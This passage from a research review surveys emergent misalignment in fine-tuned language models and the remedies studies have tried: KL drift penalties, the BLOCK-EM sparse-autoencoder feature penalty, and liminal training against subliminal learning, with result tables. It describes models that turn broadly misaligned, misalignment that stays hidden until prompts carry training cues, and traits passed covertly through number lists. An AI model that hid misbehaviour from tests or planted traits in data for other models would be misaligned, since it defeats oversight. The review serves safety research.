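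Mixing failed here even with five parts good advice to one part bad, although 5% harmless data was enough for Kaczér and colleagues. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement between such studies to their tests, because longer test prompts substantially change the measured misalignment. Similarly, in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in answer length largely explained why misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples.

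When Turner and colleagues removed the penalty and kept training on the medical data, the bad behaviour did not stay confined to medicine, and the model became generally misaligned again. They found that a generally misaligned model fits the medical data better, with a smaller change in its weights. One reader of their post suggested that this is because a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to decide whether each question is medical. It will hedge on a borderline case, such as a pain in the jaw, where a model that always gives bad advice has no need to. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried several training schedules and found none that clearly improved general alignment for the same fit to the data.

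A weak penalty can hide misalignment without preventing it. Some of Turner and colleagues' models gave no misaligned answers until the team scaled up the trained weights. *Conditional misalignment* reports a similar problem with other remedies, such as later training on harmless data. Models given these remedies passed ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the original training data. Tests of any safeguard should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data in format or subject.

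### Blocking a few internal features

A penalty on hidden representations can also target the misalignment itself. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, do this with a sparse autoencoder:

1. They train a model on bad financial advice until it is generally misaligned, then look for features whose average values have changed.
2. They keep 20 features that make the original model misbehave when strengthened in the misaligned direction, and make the misaligned model behave better when pushed the other way.
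3. They start again from the original model and train it with a penalty on those features alone.

For each answer token, the penalty is

Σₖ max(0, sₖ(zₖ − zₖ′))²

where zₖ and zₖ′ are the values of feature k in the trained and reference models. The sign sₖ is +1 if a higher value goes with misalignment and −1 if a lower one does. Movement in the harmless direction costs nothing.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same 20 features worked for six other kinds of harmful data. At λ = 13,000, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, while performance in the trained field fell by 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. An ordinary KL penalty gave a worse trade-off. The large weight also fits the suspicion that a weight of 1 was too small for LDIFS, although the two penalties are on different scales.

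Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs, even with a strong penalty. It returned even with all later layers frozen, so it probably came from other features in the same layer or earlier ones. The method also requires producing a misaligned model first, so it can't protect against kinds of misbehaviour nobody has identified yet.

### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass into a model through data that never mention it. For example, in subliminal learning, a developer tells one model that it loves owls and has it continue lists of random numbers. A second copy of the same original model, trained on those numbers without seeing the instruction, often starts to name the owl as its favourite animal. Filtering the data for mentions of owls would not remove the trait, which matters because models now write much of the training data for other models.

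Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a forward KL penalty against subliminal learning. Their method, liminal training, keeps the penalty weight λ at 1 for the first of three epochs, then lowers it steadily to zero. A model told to love a particular animal wrote the training data, which were either number lists or worked answers to GSM8K problems, and the team removed any text that mentioned the animal.

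They measured the trait as the probability that the model begins its answer to questions like "What is your favorite animal?" with that animal's name, averaged over the course of training. Each cell gives the change in percentage points with ordinary SFT, then with liminal training:

| Model | Trait, from number lists | Trait, from worked answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.2 / +0.1 | +1.07 / +0.03 | +28.7 / +26.1 |
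| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.4 / +0.1 | +1.03 / −0.11 | +14.9 / +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.1 / +0.1 | +0.32 / −0.14 | +12.5 / +13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.8 / +0.3 | +0.86 / +0.32 | +34.8 / +27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +2.2 / +0.5 | +13.32 / +4.14 | +23.9 / +25.4 |
| Average | +3.0 / +0.2 | +3.32 / +0.85 | +23.0 / +22.2 |

The penalty reduced the trait and on average kept nearly all the gain in mathematics, though Llama lost 7.3 points of its gain. The evidence from worked answers depends heavily on Gemma, because the trait barely passed to the other models even without a penalty. The team did not report how well the models learned the number-list task, so the penalty may have reduced the trait there simply by reducing learning.

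They also tested different schedules, using worked answers in French, to see whether a model can learn the mathematics without the language. This is not subliminal learning, because the French is visible in the data. Before training, the smallest Qwen model scored 29.3% on GSM8K and seemed to answer 5.5% of English questions in French, partly because of errors by the language classifier.

| Penalty | Answers in French | GSM8K accuracy |
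|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| λ = 1 throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| λ = 1 in the first epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| λ = 1 in the last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |

Yanagisawa and colleagues conclude that an early penalty works best. Part of its advantage in French comes from averaging the figures over the whole of training, which includes answers from before the late penalty began. However, the early penalty also led to much better performance in mathematics, which the averaging doesn't explain.

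Other ways of limiting change can make subliminal learning worse. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on number lists from a copy of itself with a preference for cats. The trained model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% after LoRA at rank 1. Penalties on the weights also strengthened the trait in high-rank LoRA. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple changes to the model, such as a preference for cats.

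Feng and colleagues did not add a token-by-token KL penalty to SFT, so their results don't directly contradict those of Yanagisawa and colleagues. But in a related experiment with preference training, a stronger pull towards the reference model also strengthened the hidden trait. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly for each setting, while Yanagisawa and colleagues kept theirs fixed. A KL penalty might therefore protect less well at a different learning rate. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to pass on misalignment in this way but could not do so reliably, so their results provide little evidence about dangerous traits.

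### Faults in the reference model

All these drift penalties rely on the original model behaving well. Kaczér and colleagues assume that their reference model is aligned. Thinking Machines could use the original model to restore instruction following after training on documents because it followed instructions well. If the original model flatters users or complies with some harmful requests, penalising changes to those answers helps to preserve the fault, just as Kaplan and colleagues' penalty preserved wrong answers to WeaklyKnown questions.

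Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, and a developer trains it to refuse. If the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies, then at the optimum under forward KL the model still complies 5% of the time at λ = 1 and 7.5% at λ = 3.

The penalty can also block improvements unrelated to safety, as it did with the swapped arithmetic symbols. In another test, Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason before answering GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the penalty, but only to 88% at β = 0.1 and 78% at β = 0.3. At β = 1, it fell to 61%.

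A developer who knows about a fault can correct it first, without the penalty, and use the corrected model as the reference for later training. Kaplan and colleagues did much the same when they taught the answer format before taking their snapshot. The developer can also leave the behaviour that needs to change out of the texts on which the penalty compares the models. Neither approach helps with a fault the developer has not noticed.
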